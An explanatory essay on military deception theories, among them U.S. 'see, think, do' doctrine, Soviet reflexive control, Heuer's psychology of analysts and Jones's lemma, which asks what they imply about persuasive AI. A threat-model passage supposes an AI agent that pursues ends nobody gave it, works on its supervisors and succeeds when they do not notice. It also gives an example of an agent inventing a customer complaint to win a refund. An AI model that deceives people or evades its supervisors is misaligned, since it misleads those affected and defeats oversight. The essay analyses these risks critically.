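# Military theories of shaping an adversary's decisions, and what they imply about persuasive AI

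## What does it mean to shape an opponent's decision?

*Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a U.S. Army manual for planners, defines military deception as misleading enemy decision makers to cause specific actions, or failures to act, that help the deceiver's mission. Armies have done this since antiquity, but the theories are much more recent. Soviet theorists developed reflexive control, the idea of giving an opponent grounds that will lead it to make the desired decision itself. British and American researchers mainly studied the Second World War to learn which deceptions had succeeded and why.

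Both groups wrote for human planners with human opponents. AI systems can now hold long conversations, imitate almost any style of writing and carry out tasks with many steps, so software could take over some of the work that staff officers, spies and forgers do in these theories. How much depends on what that work consists of. A small British ruse of 1942 illustrates most of its parts.

### The going map at Alam el Halfa

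In late August 1942 the British Eighth Army held a line in the Egyptian desert from the coast near El Alamein south to the Qattara Depression, which tanks could not cross. Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, commanding the German and Italian forces opposite, planned to break through the thinly held southern end by night, turn north and reach the sea behind the British. The British had dug in infantry, guns and tanks on Alam el Halfa, a ridge about 15 miles behind the line. An attack on the ridge suited them, but they feared a wider swing around it to the north-east, which would have cut their communications with Alexandria.

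So the British forged a "going map", which colours the desert according to how easily vehicles can cross it. Both armies particularly valued the British ones. The forgery showed very bad ground across the wider route and a belt of good ground leading up to the ridge and along it. The Eighth Army put it in an armoured car and abandoned the car where the Germans would find it. The two German tank divisions did head north, across very soft sand, and attacked the prepared position. General Harold Alexander, the British commander-in-chief in the Middle East, told the story in a footnote to his official despatch (The London Gazette, 1948). He wrote that the Germans had meant to go round the ridge and changed their plan because of the map, and he attributed this to General von Thoma, whom the British captured later.

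The U.S. Army's *FM 90-2*, a doctrinal manual on deception from the late 1980s, presents the story as a straightforward success in which the enemy accepted a false map as real.

It is much less certain that the map changed Rommel's plan. Alexander does not explain how von Thoma knew, and a different general, Walther Nehring, led the Africa Corps, Rommel's main German tank force, into the battle. The New Zealand official history, *Alam Halfa and Alamein*, follows the German plan and advance almost hour by hour without mentioning a map. In its account, the original plan already sent the Africa Corps over Alam el Halfa and a neighbouring ridge, while a reconnaissance group made the longer journey to cut the coast road. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to go round Alam el Halfa. However, this could be the plan as the map had altered it, since Alexander dates the ruse only to "shortly before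 the battle" and neither account establishes the order of events.

The German route did become narrower on the day, but the forgery isn't needed to explain why. Rommel wanted his force lined up and facing north by 5 a.m. on 31 August. Minefields, bombing and soft sand delayed it and used up petrol that he could not replace, and at about nine he ordered the tank divisions straight for the ridge. G. P. B. Roberts, who commanded the British tank brigade there, recalled in *A Battle Report* (1956, with Liddell Hart and Bayerlein) that the German tanks swung east, as if to pass some 1,200 yards in front of his forward positions, then halted and turned to face him. The New Zealand history attributes the turn to British tanks that showed themselves and opened fire, but Roberts remembered ordering his units to hold their fire and gave no reason for the halt.

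The map is also hard to credit because the British had set out two dummy tank brigades, hoping to turn light enemy columns north towards the ridge, and had sent light tanks forward as bait. If something did lure the Germans, it could have been the map, the dummy brigades or the light tanks. And *Alam Halfa and Alamein* attributes the offensive's failure to lack of petrol and lack of fighter cover.

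The British planted the map and the Germans went roughly where it pointed, but the only evidence that the map influenced their route is one prisoner's word. The case is useful for illustrating how a deception works, but it is weak evidence that deception is effective.

### See, think, do

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, the deception manual for all the US armed services, divides the kind of deception the forgers were attempting into "see, think, do". The target sees a piece of evidence, draws a conclusion from it, and acts or holds back as a result.

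The planner goes through the same steps in reverse. He first decides what action he wants the enemy to take, then what belief would lead the enemy to take it, and only then what evidence to show or hide. With the going map, the action was an advance on the ridge. Rommel would choose that if he believed the ground to the east would slow his tanks and the ground towards the ridge would carry them. A British map showing this, found in an abandoned British vehicle, might convince him.

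The manuals require planners to begin by writing down the action they want the enemy to take, with a time and a place. One of the U.S. Army's examples is to make the enemy hold its armoured reserve where it cannot affect the main attack until 36 hours after the start. The plan includes a belief only because the action depends on it, and a diagram in the joint manual includes the reminder "Target must act, not just think." A staff that is good at forgery may instead start with what it could get the enemy to believe, and may end up with a convincing falsehood that is of no use.

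Four terms describe the parts of such a plan. The *target* is the person or body whose decision the influencer wants to shape. Here the target was Rommel, not the soldier who searched the car, because only Rommel could change the army's route. A *channel* is any route by which information reaches the target, such as an agent, a sensor, a newspaper or a chatbot. A channel usually has several stages. Somebody had to find the map, judge whether it was genuine and bring it to the planning table, and anyone involved could have delayed it, summarised it badly or thrown it away. The American manuals, which call channels "conduits", tell planners to trace every stage and allow for the time it takes.

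A *preconception* is what the target believes or expects before the influencer acts. The Germans' good opinion of British maps was one, and without it the forgery would have been useless. The abandoned car relied on a more general habit, which the U.S. Army notes in its advice on planting material: people tend to trust information they have earned over information they are given. Soldiers who search a captured vehicle feel that they have earned what they find.

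*Feedback* is what the influencer learns about how the target has read the information and reacted to it. The British had little of it. They could watch German tanks move north, but they would have seen the same movement if a petrol shortage alone had caused it, and von Thoma's testimony came too late to guide anyone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff separate two kinds of measurement for this reason. The first covers "see", meaning whether the planned evidence went out and reached the target. The second covers "think" and "do", meaning what the target concluded and whether that conclusion is leading towards the action wanted.

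An attempt to shape a decision can create the intended belief and still fail to produce the intended action. Sometimes the wrong person holds the belief. According to *Alam Halfa and Alamein*, whoever kept the war diaries of Rommel's army and of the Africa Corps evidently doubted on the morning of 31 August that the offensive would succeed, and the entries suggest alternatives as far-reaching as an immediate withdrawal. But the decision was Rommel's, and he went on with the attack. In other cases the right person holds the belief but cannot act on it. A general who was certain that the eastern route was excellent would still have avoided it if his tanks could not carry enough petrol for the distance. A belief may also arrive after the decision, or be compatible with several decisions. A commander who learns that the enemy is waiting at a ridge might avoid it, bombard it or bring up more guns,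 and the planner who passed him the news cannot control which he chooses.

The reverse also happens, when a target does what the influencer wanted for reasons of its own, as may well have happened at Alam el Halfa. Both gaps matter for any claim about how powerful human or machine persuasion is. A changed answer on a questionnaire is evidence about "think", but by itself is only weak evidence about "do".

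### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Honest persuasion could also have brought Rommel's tanks to the ridge. If the ground to the east really had been impassable, an officer on his own staff could have shown him an accurate survey. The officer would have been offering evidence and reasons he believed to be true, and leaving Rommel free to check them. Rommel would still have gone through the same sequence of seeing, thinking and doing. The scheme describes how influence leads to action, but does not distinguish honest persuasion from deception.

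Deception aims to create or maintain a false belief. According to the older U.S. Army manual, a deceiver can do this using only true statements, if the selection misleads. A real map with one sheet missing could serve the same purpose as a forged one. Recognising deception therefore requires knowing what the influencer wanted the target to believe, which checking each statement for accuracy will not always reveal.

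Coercion changes the consequences of an opponent's options. The minefields in the south made some routes slower and deadlier than others, which Rommel had to take into account however well informed he was. They did not give him a false idea of the desert. A threat works the same way if the person making it can carry it out. If they can't, the threat is a bluff, which is both deception and attempted coercion.

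Manipulation is the hardest of the four to define, and people use the word loosely for any underhand influence, including deception. In the narrower sense, it means getting a decision by exploiting a weakness in how the target decides, without offering a good reason for it. The weakness might be vanity, fear, loyalty to a friend or a dislike of backing down in public. Someone can flatter a commander into a rash attack, for example, without telling him anything false about the enemy. Inventing a deadline so that he has no time to consult his staff is both manipulation and deception. Real operations mix the methods, and a single message can contain a true fact, a false one and a threat.

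The distinctions matter in judging AI because measuring an effect does not show which method produced it. A chatbot could shift a person's view of a tax just as far with made-up figures as with accurate ones the person had never seen, but only the made-up figures are a reason for alarm.

Military deception in the strict sense targets a commander or a small group with the power to give an order. An *influence operation* is an organised effort, often covert, to change what an audience believes or does, and the audience may be an entire electorate. American doctrine separates the two on legal grounds. A U.S. Army manual requires further legal review before a deception may deliberately target anyone outside the enemy's military decision-making, and, as the Federation of American Scientists has pointed out, it forbids deception aimed at the American public or news media. To mislead one general,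 a planner needs detailed knowledge of how that general gets information and makes decisions. An operation aimed at millions can work with rough knowledge and a low success rate if each attempt takes few resources, but it is harder to tell whether it has achieved anything because it doesn't target a single decision.

### Threat models and two kinds of actor

To judge a danger, security specialists use a *threat model*, a description of who might do harm, what they want, what means they have, whom they would target and which conditions must hold for them to succeed. The claim that "AI could manipulate people" specifies little beyond the means. Each part of a threat model can be challenged separately. A sceptic may accept that an actor has the means but deny that it could reach the target, and evidence can settle that disagreement.

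There are two kinds of actor to consider with AI. The first is people who use AI to influence other people: governments, their contractors, political campaigns, companies and criminals. These people choose the aim and use the AI as a tool. Armed forces are already testing such tools. In May, Soldier Systems' *The Invisible Front* (2026) reported that soldiers from the US Army's 7th Psychological Operations Battalion, which works to influence foreign audiences, took experimental AI systems into a training exercise in Louisiana.

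The second kind of actor is an AI agent that influences people for ends nobody gave it. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and accounts, with little human direction. It has "ends" in this sense if its actions keep pushing towards some outcome and adjust when something gets in the way, whether or not it has feelings or intentions like a person's.

| | British planners, 1942 | People using AI | An AI agent with ends nobody gave it |
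|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Eighth Army staff | A state, company, campaign or criminal group | The AI system |
| Aim | German tanks attack at the ridge | Whatever its users want: a vote, a payment, a retreat | An outcome that no user or developer asked for |
| Means | A forged map in an abandoned car | Text, images, voices and accounts that AI produces or runs | The messages, tools and accounts that came with its task |
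| Target | Rommel | One official, or a large audience | Anyone who can help or stop it, including its supervisors |
| Conditions for success | The Germans find the map, trust it, cannot test it, and are still free to choose their route | A channel to the target, credibility, and some knowledge of what the target believes | The same, and supervisors who do not notice or do not step in |

The boundary between the two kinds is not always sharp. For example, a company might tell an agent to get a refund from a supplier, and the agent might invent a complaint from a nonexistent customer. The company chose the goal, but no person chose to deceive the supplier, which the agent did as a step towards the refund. The deception belongs with the second kind because an instruction to stop deceiving suppliers would have to go to the agent rather than to a person.

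The military scheme is also harder to apply to the second kind. "See, think, do" assumes a planner who decides what the enemy should do, works back from there, and usually writes the plan down. Historians can sometimes find the plan and compare it with the result. An AI agent may leave no statement of its aim, or an unreliable one, and investigators then have to infer the aim from the agent's conduct, much as an intelligence officer does with an enemy.

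## How does the Soviet theory of reflexive control work?

American planners start with the action they want an opponent to take and work backwards to the evidence they will show him. The Soviet theorists of reflexive control concentrated on how an opponent reasons from what he sees to what he decides. They thought a planner who could reproduce that reasoning closely enough could give the opponent premises chosen to lead him to the decision the planner wanted.

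### Origins in a military computing centre

Vladimir Lefebvre, a mathematical psychologist who later emigrated to the United States, founded the theory. Chotikul (1986), in *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, traced its early years for the US Naval Postgraduate School, partly by questioning Lefebvre.

In the early 1960s Lefebvre worked at a Soviet defence ministry computing centre that was trying to improve military decisions. His colleagues used game theory, the mathematics of choosing well when the result depends on what others choose. In 1963 he proposed a different system with three parts: one to simulate his own side's decisions, one to simulate the adversary's, and one to decide. His critics objected that a sound plan should guarantee a minimum result whatever the enemy does, so it shouldn't depend on a guess about the enemy's decisions.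 Lefebvre replied that the enemy's decisions could be influenced. An adversary chooses using information about the battlefield and the two armies, so changing that information may lead him to prefer the choice that suits you.

According to Chotikul, a KGB officer named Panov wrote a classified report on this work in 1968, and the subject became secret soon afterwards. She treats the secrecy as a sign of how much the Soviet leadership valued the theory. But her source for the secrecy is Lefebvre, who was urging Americans to take his ideas more seriously. She also writes that Soviet publications for officers mentioned reflexive control quite often.

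The Soviet armed forces were slow to adopt reflexive control. Kamphuis (2018) dates formal adoption to the late 1970s. Before then, no Soviet military handbook contained the term, and officers who published on the idea called it "control of the enemy". Kamphuis cites the analyst Keir Giles, who thinks the term has dropped out of current Russian sources. In *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory*, however, Thomas (2019) found several entries for it in a 2018 Russian military dictionary and a full discussion in the navy's journal in 2017.

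### The filter and its weak link

Lefebvre defined reflexive control as a process in which one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions to another" (as translated in Thomas, 2004, *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*). A later definition adds that the opponent makes the predetermined decision "voluntarily". The opponent must reason for himself without noticing that someone else chose the premises.

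"Reflexive" here refers to reflection, in the sense of holding another person's thoughts in one's own mind, and has little to do with knee-jerk reactions. "Control" comes from cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves and one another. Most cybernetic control needs feedback, as when a thermostat measures a room's temperature and corrects it. Chotikul reports that Soviet experiments had shown reflexive control to work without feedback, though she doesn't describe the experiments. This would be very useful in war, where feedback is scarce.

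In Colonel S. Leonenko's 1995 version of the theory, the planner mainly studies the opponent's *filter*, the concepts, knowledge, habits and experience that a commander uses to sort true reports from false ones and useful reports from useless ones. The filter includes the enemy's favourite ways of fighting and a psychological portrait of the people in charge, including their biographies and personal weaknesses. The planner's chief task is to find the weak link in the filter and exploit it.

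A weak link can be a reasonable belief. The German army had learned from experience to trust British desert maps, and the forgers of 1942 relied on that trust. Armies can't check every report from scratch, so they need rules about which sources to trust. Such a rule becomes a weak link once an opponent knows about it and can produce something that satisfies it.

### Degrees of reflexion

Leonenko also distinguished degrees of reflexion, according to how much of the opponent's thinking a commander takes into account. In an invented example, Commander A has to cross a river by a bridge with a good road or a ford with a bad one. Commander B has one reserve force, which can guard only one crossing. B's fuel depot is beside the ford.

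At degree 0, A ignores B altogether. He chooses the bridge because the road is better.

At degree 1, A tries to predict B but assumes that B is not thinking about him. A therefore predicts that B will keep his reserve where it is easiest to supply, next to the fuel at the ford. A chooses the bridge again, this time because he expects it to be unguarded.

At degree 2, A assumes that B reasons at degree 1, so B will expect A to take the better road and will move his reserve to the bridge. A therefore chooses the ford.

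Feints also become possible at degree 2. If B ignores A, A's pretended plans won't affect him, although a false chart of the river still might. But if B is trying to predict A, A can send engineers to repair the bridge road in daylight. B sees them, concludes that the attack will come over the bridge, and guards it for what seem to be his own good reasons.

Thomas reports the Russian view that the side with the higher degree has the better chance of winning. The river example suggests that this is not always true. Suppose A reasons at degree 2, but B is at degree 0 and has not thought about A at all. B's reserve is still by its fuel at the ford, and A's plan takes him into it. A needs a correct estimate of how B thinks. Chotikul warns planners against underestimating an opponent's degree, but overestimating it can do just as much harm.

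Lefebvre told her that American society was at degree 0, and Soviet society was at degree 1 and rising fast. He seems to have had no measurements to support this, and it is hard to see how an entire society could have a single degree.

Western researchers also study layered reasoning. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a comparison of Russian and Western research, matches the later Russian theory of "reflexive games" with Western work on hierarchies of belief and with "level-k" models, in which players reason to different depths about one another.

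Lefebvre invented a notation for keeping track of who believes what. A letter stands for one element of a decision, such as a goal, a doctrine or the decision itself, and subscripts show whose mind it is in. If $P$ is a decision, then $P_y$ is the decision that Y makes, and $P_{yx}$ is Y's decision as X imagines it. Among the forms of reflexive control that Chotikul lists is "transferring a decision":

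$$P_{yx} \rightarrow P_y$$

X has a decision in mind for Y, and it becomes the decision Y actually makes. Other versions of the formula describe the same process for Y's picture of the situation, Y's goal and Y's doctrine. Longer subscripts describe beliefs about beliefs, so $P_{yxy}$ is what Y believes X expects Y to decide. The notation makes a complicated chain of beliefs easy to write down, but it doesn't help a planner with the hard parts, which are working out which message would produce the intended change and how likely it is to work.

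Captain First Rank F. Chausov, writing in the Russian navy's journal in 1999, offered a way to measure the danger that Lefebvre's critics had pointed to in the 1960s. Thomas describes Chausov's measure of risk as the difference between the effectiveness that a plan guarantees whatever the enemy does and the effectiveness that the commander projects for the situation he expects. Suppose that A could get eight battalions across the ford if B's reserve has gone to the bridge, but only two if the reserve is waiting at the ford. A's risk is the difference of six battalions, which can cross only if B is fooled.

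### From ultimatums to lost documents

Soviet and Russian officers put more effort into listing methods than into algebra. Major General M. D. Ionov, who began writing about the subject in the 1970s, set out four groups of methods in a 1995 article, which Thomas summarises.

The first is power pressure. A government might put its forces on alert and issue an ultimatum, so that giving in looks safer to the other side than fighting. Ionov also included weapons tests, limited strikes, and mercy towards an enemy's ally that has stopped fighting, which gives the remaining allies a reason to stop too.

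Ionov's second group consists of ways to present false information about the situation. An army can build mock installations, appear weak where it is strong, or deliberately lose important documents. The forged map in the abandoned armoured car would belong in this group.

The third is influence on the enemy's "decision-making algorithm", the routine a headquarters uses to turn reports into orders. For example, a state could publish a distorted version of its own military doctrine. An enemy staff that studied it would then apply the wrong rules to accurate reports and prepare for the wrong kind of attack.

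The last group alters the time available for a decision. An unexpected attack does this directly. Ionov suggested a subtler method, passing the enemy information about a similar earlier conflict so that the enemy hurriedly adopts a ready-made answer instead of working out a new one.

These methods include not only deception but also coercion, such as an ultimatum backed by real force. In another 1995 article, Ionov even counted deliberate cruelty to civilians or prisoners among the harsher forms of pressure. He also noted that an enemy might discover the attempt and respond with one of his own, and that better reconnaissance was making false information easier to expose. He thought a coalition would be harder to control than a single state because each member has its own politics and ways of thinking.

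In 1997, Colonel S. A. Komov published a list of eleven methods of information warfare that he called "intellectual". They are easier to compare when grouped by what they do to the target.

| Effect on the target | Komov's methods | How they are supposed to work |
|---|---|---|
| It sends forces to the wrong place | Distraction, deception | A real or imaginary threat to a flank, the rear or some other region draws its attention and troops there |
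| It cannot make sense of its information | Overload | It receives too many messages, or messages that contradict one another |
| It holds back | Paralysis, deterrence, pacification | It fears for a vital interest, believes the other side is unbeatable, or takes preparations for an attack to be routine training |
| It acts to its own disadvantage | Provocation, exhaustion | It does something that helps the other side, or wastes its strength on useless operations before the real fight |
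| It loses unity or support | Division, pressure, suggestion | An ally comes to think it must act against the coalition, a population loses faith in its government, or legal, moral and ideological arguments weaken resolve |

A planner using this list would find that the same action can have opposite effects. Massing troops on a border might deter a neighbour from acting or provoke him into striking first. Komov defines the intended effects but not the conditions that produce them, so the planner has to rely on his knowledge of the particular opponent. The last row of the table also departs from Lefebvre's idea of controlling a specific decision, because discrediting a government in the eyes of its people could lead many people to make different decisions.

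The American analyst Clifford Reid, working only from Soviet sources, divided reflexive control into ten categories in 1987. In the first seven, the influencer conveys something to the opponent, such as a false picture of the situation or a false idea of the influencer's own goals, perceptions or doctrine. Thomas illustrates one of these with a basketball player's feint, which misleads a defender about where the player means to go. The other three are control through a third party, control of an opponent who is himself attempting reflexive control, and control of an opponent who decides by game theory. An opponent who uses game theory is vulnerable because, if he always calculates the best move from the information he has, anyone who knows his method and can alter that information can predict his move.

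### Leonenko on computers

By the 1990s, military staffs were using computers to process reports and compare options. Leonenko argued that this could either hinder or help reflexive control. Computers sort data quickly and accurately, which makes it easier to see through an opponent's scheme. But they lack intuition, so they might miss a scheme that would make an experienced officer suspicious.

The abandoned map shows how both could be true. A computer might find the false patches of soft sand within minutes by comparing the map with air photographs and earlier surveys of the desert. But it would not flag how odd it was for a trained crew to leave such a useful map behind. Whether a computer helps the target therefore depends on whether the clue to the deception is an inconsistency in the data or something odd about the circumstances.

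Leonenko was particularly concerned about reconnaissance equipment and weapon guidance systems, which register signals without understanding the situation. Thomas writes that an influencer can attack both the sensors that collect information and the people who interpret it. He gives the example of Yugoslav forces in Kosovo, whose decoys fooled NATO's sensors and led NATO to fire at fake targets. Later writing still includes both layers. For example, *Applying Principles of Reflexive Control in Information and Cyber Operations* explains that the Russian concept of information covers technical data as well as what people think.

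His description fits the computers of 1995, which followed rules programmers had written. Today's AI systems are a different kind of target, but his question about what a machine would fail to find suspicious still applies to them.

### Three claimed successes

Thomas gives two examples of the theory in use by Moscow and reports a third that some Russians attribute to the United States.

The most dramatic example dates from October 1993, when opponents of President Boris Yeltsin were occupying the parliament building in Moscow. Their leaders were Ruslan Khasbulatov, the speaker of parliament, and Alexander Rutskoi, the former vice-president. The story goes that, on the day of a huge demonstration in their support, the police let the crowd overrun a police communications post. The authorities then broadcast a staged conversation on an unused frequency. Two men posing as senior interior ministry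 officers discussed storming the building, and one kept insisting that they get "the Chechen", meaning Khasbulatov, and kill him if necessary. Within minutes Khasbulatov and Rutskoi came out on the balcony and told the crowd to capture the Ostankino television station, which gave Yeltsin a justification for moving against them.

Thomas heard this from an interior ministry lieutenant in Moscow in 1994 and cites no other source. He doesn't say what part the lieutenant played, or how anyone knew that the two leaders had heard the broadcast. The reasoning it supposedly triggered is also odd, because leaders who thought troops were about to storm their building had good reason to keep thousands of supporters around it, yet these two sent theirs away. The crowd's success against the police may have been enough to embolden the leaders without the broadcast. Even if the lieutenant is right that officers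 staged the conversation, it may have had no effect.

In the second case, from the Cold War, the Soviet Union paraded fake intercontinental missiles with what looked like enormous warheads, to make its arsenal seem more formidable. The organisers knew that foreign military attachés attended these parades and would report what they saw. They also prepared supporting false evidence for Western intelligence services to find when they investigated. Besides impressing Western governments, they hoped to make Western scientists waste time trying to copy technology that didn't exist.

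The story describes a plan well. Soviet officials had a channel they knew to be reliable, and they had thought about how the target would check the information. But the only source is a 1999 Russian newspaper article, and Thomas names no Western laboratory that wasted time on the missiles and no government that changed a decision because of them. In the American manuals' terms, the story covers what the target was meant to see, and perhaps what it thought, but not what it did. If the West had believed in the missiles, it might have built more of its own, which would hardly have helped the Soviet Union.

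The third case concerns the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme of the 1980s to develop defences against nuclear missiles. Thomas reports that some Russians regard it as a classic example of reflexive control, in which exaggerated claims about American achievements drew the Soviet Union into a technological race that exhausted its economy. This claim would need evidence that American officials intended this effect, that Soviet leaders spent substantially more because of the programme, and that the extra spending did serious damage. Thomas provides none. A 2018 master's thesis by King repeats the story, apparently from Thomas, so it adds no independent support.

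Some Russians wonder whether the American concept of information warfare is a trick to make Russia spend money on technology it cannot master. People who think this way can interpret almost any expensive American project as a trap, and can interpret a decision not to build it the same way.

### Is it more than a new name for deception?

Reflexive control can be criticized as merely a new name for an old idea, partly because of how Lefebvre himself described it. In a 1967 passage quoted in Klarić and Mandić's *Russian Utilization of Reflexive Control*, he described provocation, lying and deception in general as results of reflexive control. OODA Loop, a security trade publication, says the theory repackages much of what people associate with Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese writer on war. Thomas takes the theory very seriously, but even he concedes in a note that Reid's first seven categories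 are essentially those of deception.

The concept has also broadened over time. In his 2019 report, Thomas counts a 2012 phishing email as an example. Supporters of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny received a document presented as instructions for a rally, and opening it installed software that wrecked their files. The recipients thought they were acting for themselves while serving the sender's purpose. That fits Thomas's general definition, which is broad enough to cover any baited trap.

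A more serious difficulty is that the theory can explain any outcome. If the target does what the influencer wanted, that counts as control. If not, the influencer chose the wrong weak link, or the target had a higher degree of reflexion. For instance, de Kievit sorts Russia's actions around its 2022 invasion of Ukraine into twelve mechanisms, eleven from Komov and one of his own, and applies the labels to failures as readily as to successes. Such a classification can still be useful, but the number of actions that fit it isn't evidence that the methods work.

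Reflexive control may contribute little even when it appears to succeed. The Institute for the Study of War's *Putin's Information Warfare In Ukraine* argues that earlier Russian reflexive control mainly persuaded Western leaders to stay on the sidelines, which they mostly wanted to do anyway. Under the theory, planners should choose such targets, because an opponent's existing inclinations are the easiest premises to exploit. But the more closely planners follow this advice, the more likely it is that the target would have made the same decision without them, which makes success especially hard to prove.

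Defenders such as Martínez Pontijas (2020), in *Reflexive Control*, reply that the theory is much more than Russian-style disinformation because it deals with the whole basis on which an opponent decides. They have a point, since a planner can also use accurate information, real threats or the enemy's own procedures. Saíz Lasheras, in *Reflexive Control, between legend and reality*, blames much of the confusion on writers who have mixed Lefebvre's scientific work with loose talk of "hybrid war". Lefebvre may not be to blame for some of the later exaggerations, but his own definition was already very broad.

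*Countering Online Propaganda and Extremism* describes many accounts of Russian influence as "informed speculation" and proposes reflexive control as a framework that could help to test them. Investigators can use the framework to look for the premise the influencer supplied, how it reached the target, and the decision it was meant to produce. They would still need a plan written before the event and some record of the target's reasoning, and none of Thomas's three cases includes either.

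Reflexive control is more convincing as a planning exercise than as a way to control an enemy, because a staff could benefit from the exercise even if it had never changed an enemy's mind. Garvin (2017) recommends it to military planners as a way to examine their assumptions, but warns that it is no panacea. Chotikul made a similar point three decades earlier. She accepted that exact control of human thought might never be possible, but argued that attempting it forces a staff to study how its opponent thinks and to work through his possible replies.

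## Why do capable opponents fall for deception, and how often?

The British were probably the most accomplished military deceivers of the Second World War, but Germany still fooled them. Hitler gave up Sea Lion, his plan to invade Britain, in autumn 1940, yet a rather flimsy German deception campaign kept the British expecting an invasion for more than a year afterwards. Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), a study of surprise and deception in war since 1914, treats the case as typical. Whaley found that deceivers nearly always succeeded, even when their victims were skilled at deceiving others.

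The best-known explanation is psychological. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer (1981) used laboratory experiments to explain why intelligence staffs misjudge an enemy. He thought deceivers owe much of their success to ordinary habits of thought that usually serve people well.

### How people handle evidence

Heuer starts from Herbert Simon's idea that the world is too complicated for anyone to take in whole, so people build a simplified model of it and reason sensibly within that model. Clear evidence can correct the model, but most of what reaches an intelligence staff is vague, and people tend to see what they expect in vague evidence.

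Starting early makes this worse. Psychologists found in the 1960s that people who first see a blurred image have trouble recognising it even after it becomes clearer. An analyst who has followed a crisis since its first signs is in a similar position, and a minister who comes to it later, with better information, may understand it more easily.

Reports also arrive one at a time, so an analyst can dismiss each one separately. Suppose a staff is 90 percent sure that an attack will come in the north. A source who is right four times out of five reports that it will come in the south. The staff should now be about 69 percent sure of the north. If a second, independent source of the same quality also reports the south, that figure should fall to about 36 percent. But the staff may dismiss the first report as a probable mistake, go back to 90 percent, and then treat the second report the same way.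 If it keeps doing this, it will never change its mind, even though each dismissal looks reasonable.

According to Heuer, American analysts said that before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 they had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and never reviewed the accumulated evidence as a whole. Once an analyst has put a judgement in writing, he and his organisation also have an interest in defending it.

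Impressions can persist even after the evidence for them is discredited. In one experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and the experimenters told each participant, at random, that they were doing well or badly. After the experimenters explained that the feedback was random, both participants and observers still tended to believe what they had first heard about the participants' ability. Heuer's explanation, which he calls somewhat speculative, is that people invent causes for whatever they learn. A participant who hears that she is good at the task thinks of reasons why she would be, and she still has those reasons after learning that the feedback was meaningless.

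A staff that discovers one of its spies works for the enemy may therefore go on believing what the spy reported. A staff may also reject the evidence that a spy has changed sides. During the war, the British controlled several German agents and tried to discredit one of them so that the Germans would trust the others more. The Germans would not believe that he had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved.

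People are also more confident in a small amount of consistent evidence than in a larger amount that contains some contradictions. But two or three reports can agree by chance, or because the same person wrote them all. People also tend to treat a report as certain once they have accepted it as probably true. A staff that accepts reports one by one will therefore be much too confident in a conclusion that depends on all of them. If three independent reports each have an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 51 percent.

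Heuer cites research in which additional information generally made people more confident but not more accurate, because they fitted it into the view they already held. People also don't readily notice what is missing. In another experiment, people who were given an incomplete diagram of the ways a system could fail overlooked gaps that should have been easy to see. Leaving something out is therefore less risky for a deceiver than including something wrong.

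Telling analysts to be more suspicious has a similar weakness. An analyst who suspects deception still has to decide which reports are false, and he will usually pick the ones that contradict what he already believes. If the deceiver has been encouraging that belief, the analyst throws out the true reports and keeps the false ones. Heuer had more hope for systematically testing rival explanations, though he expected only modest gains.

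He was also cautious about applying laboratory results to war and diplomacy, and admitted that it is hard to show that any of these tendencies was the main cause of a particular historical mistake. Analysts on his courses broadly agreed that the tendencies affected their work, and he informally reproduced several of the experiments with them. This is some support, but people who have just learned about a bias can easily find examples of it.

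### Magruder's principle and Jones's lemma

If people cling to their beliefs, a deceiver should encourage an existing belief rather than try to create a new one. American doctrine calls this Magruder's principle. Heuer thought that deceptions which follow it seldom fail, because the target overlooks contrary evidence, finds innocent explanations for leaks, and interprets even badly made signals as the deceiver hoped.

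The same habits make it harder for a deceiver to change a target's mind. In that case, Heuer advised, the deceiver should begin with evidence strong enough to make the target take the new idea seriously, and follow it quickly with more. Starting with small hints is likely to fail because the target may have ignored or forgotten them by the time the important evidence arrives. Planners also tend to overestimate how clear their message is, because after many meetings about it they know exactly what to look for and the enemy doesn't.

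Magruder's principle can affect the real plan as well as the false one. A commander could attack where the enemy expects him and try to change that expectation, or leave the expectation alone and attack somewhere else. The second course needs much less deception, but it may mean giving up the best place to attack.

Jones's lemma, named after R. V. Jones, who led British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, holds that deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels that the deceiver doesn't control. If each such channel independently has a one-in-five chance of exposing a deception, the deception survives one channel 80 percent of the time, five channels 33 percent of the time and ten channels 11 percent of the time. These figures depend on the channels being independent, so two newspapers that print the same agency report count as one channel.

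Controlling several channels has the opposite effect, because they can confirm one another. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) quotes a deception planner at the Allied supreme headquarters in Europe, who wrote in September 1944 that an enemy will not act on information from one source unless at least one other confirms it. In the example of the attack from north or south, a deceiver who controlled both sources could lower the staff's estimate from 90 percent to 36 percent with two false reports. The staff's arithmetic would be correct, and its only mistake would be to assume that the sources were independent.

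Heuer's psychology suggests that uncontrolled channels are less dangerous to a deceiver than Jones's lemma implies. A channel can carry the truth without exposing the deception if the target explains the truth away. Before Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, dozens of clues to its intentions reached the Russians, but Stalin apparently dismissed the warnings as attempts by other countries to provoke a war. The two ideas are compatible if the chance of exposure depends on what the target already believes. Extra channels should then be a more serious problem for a deceiver who is trying to change the target's mind than for one who is telling him what he expects to hear.

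### Ambiguity, misdirection and the site game

Daniel and Herbig distinguish two kinds of deception by their effect on the target. *Ambiguity deception*, or A-deception, makes the target less certain by adding plausible alternatives. *Misdirection*, or M-deception, makes him more certain of one falsehood.

*FM 90-2*, the US Army manual, illustrates the difference with a simple game. An attacker can strike either of two sites. The defender can guard only one and has no idea which to choose, so the attacker finds his site undefended half the time. If the attacker can create a credible threat to a third site, the defender has to choose among three, and the attacker's chance rises to two-thirds. With $n$ equally credible sites it is

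$$P(\text{undefended}) = \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Each new threat adds less than the one before. Going from two sites to three adds about 17 percentage points, from three to four adds 8, and from nine to ten adds only about 1. Having more threats also makes it harder to keep them all believable. The planners of the deception for the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily dropped several simulated threats because the Germans would have found so many hard to believe. They also worried that the Germans might notice that Sicily was almost the only place the Allies were not threatening.

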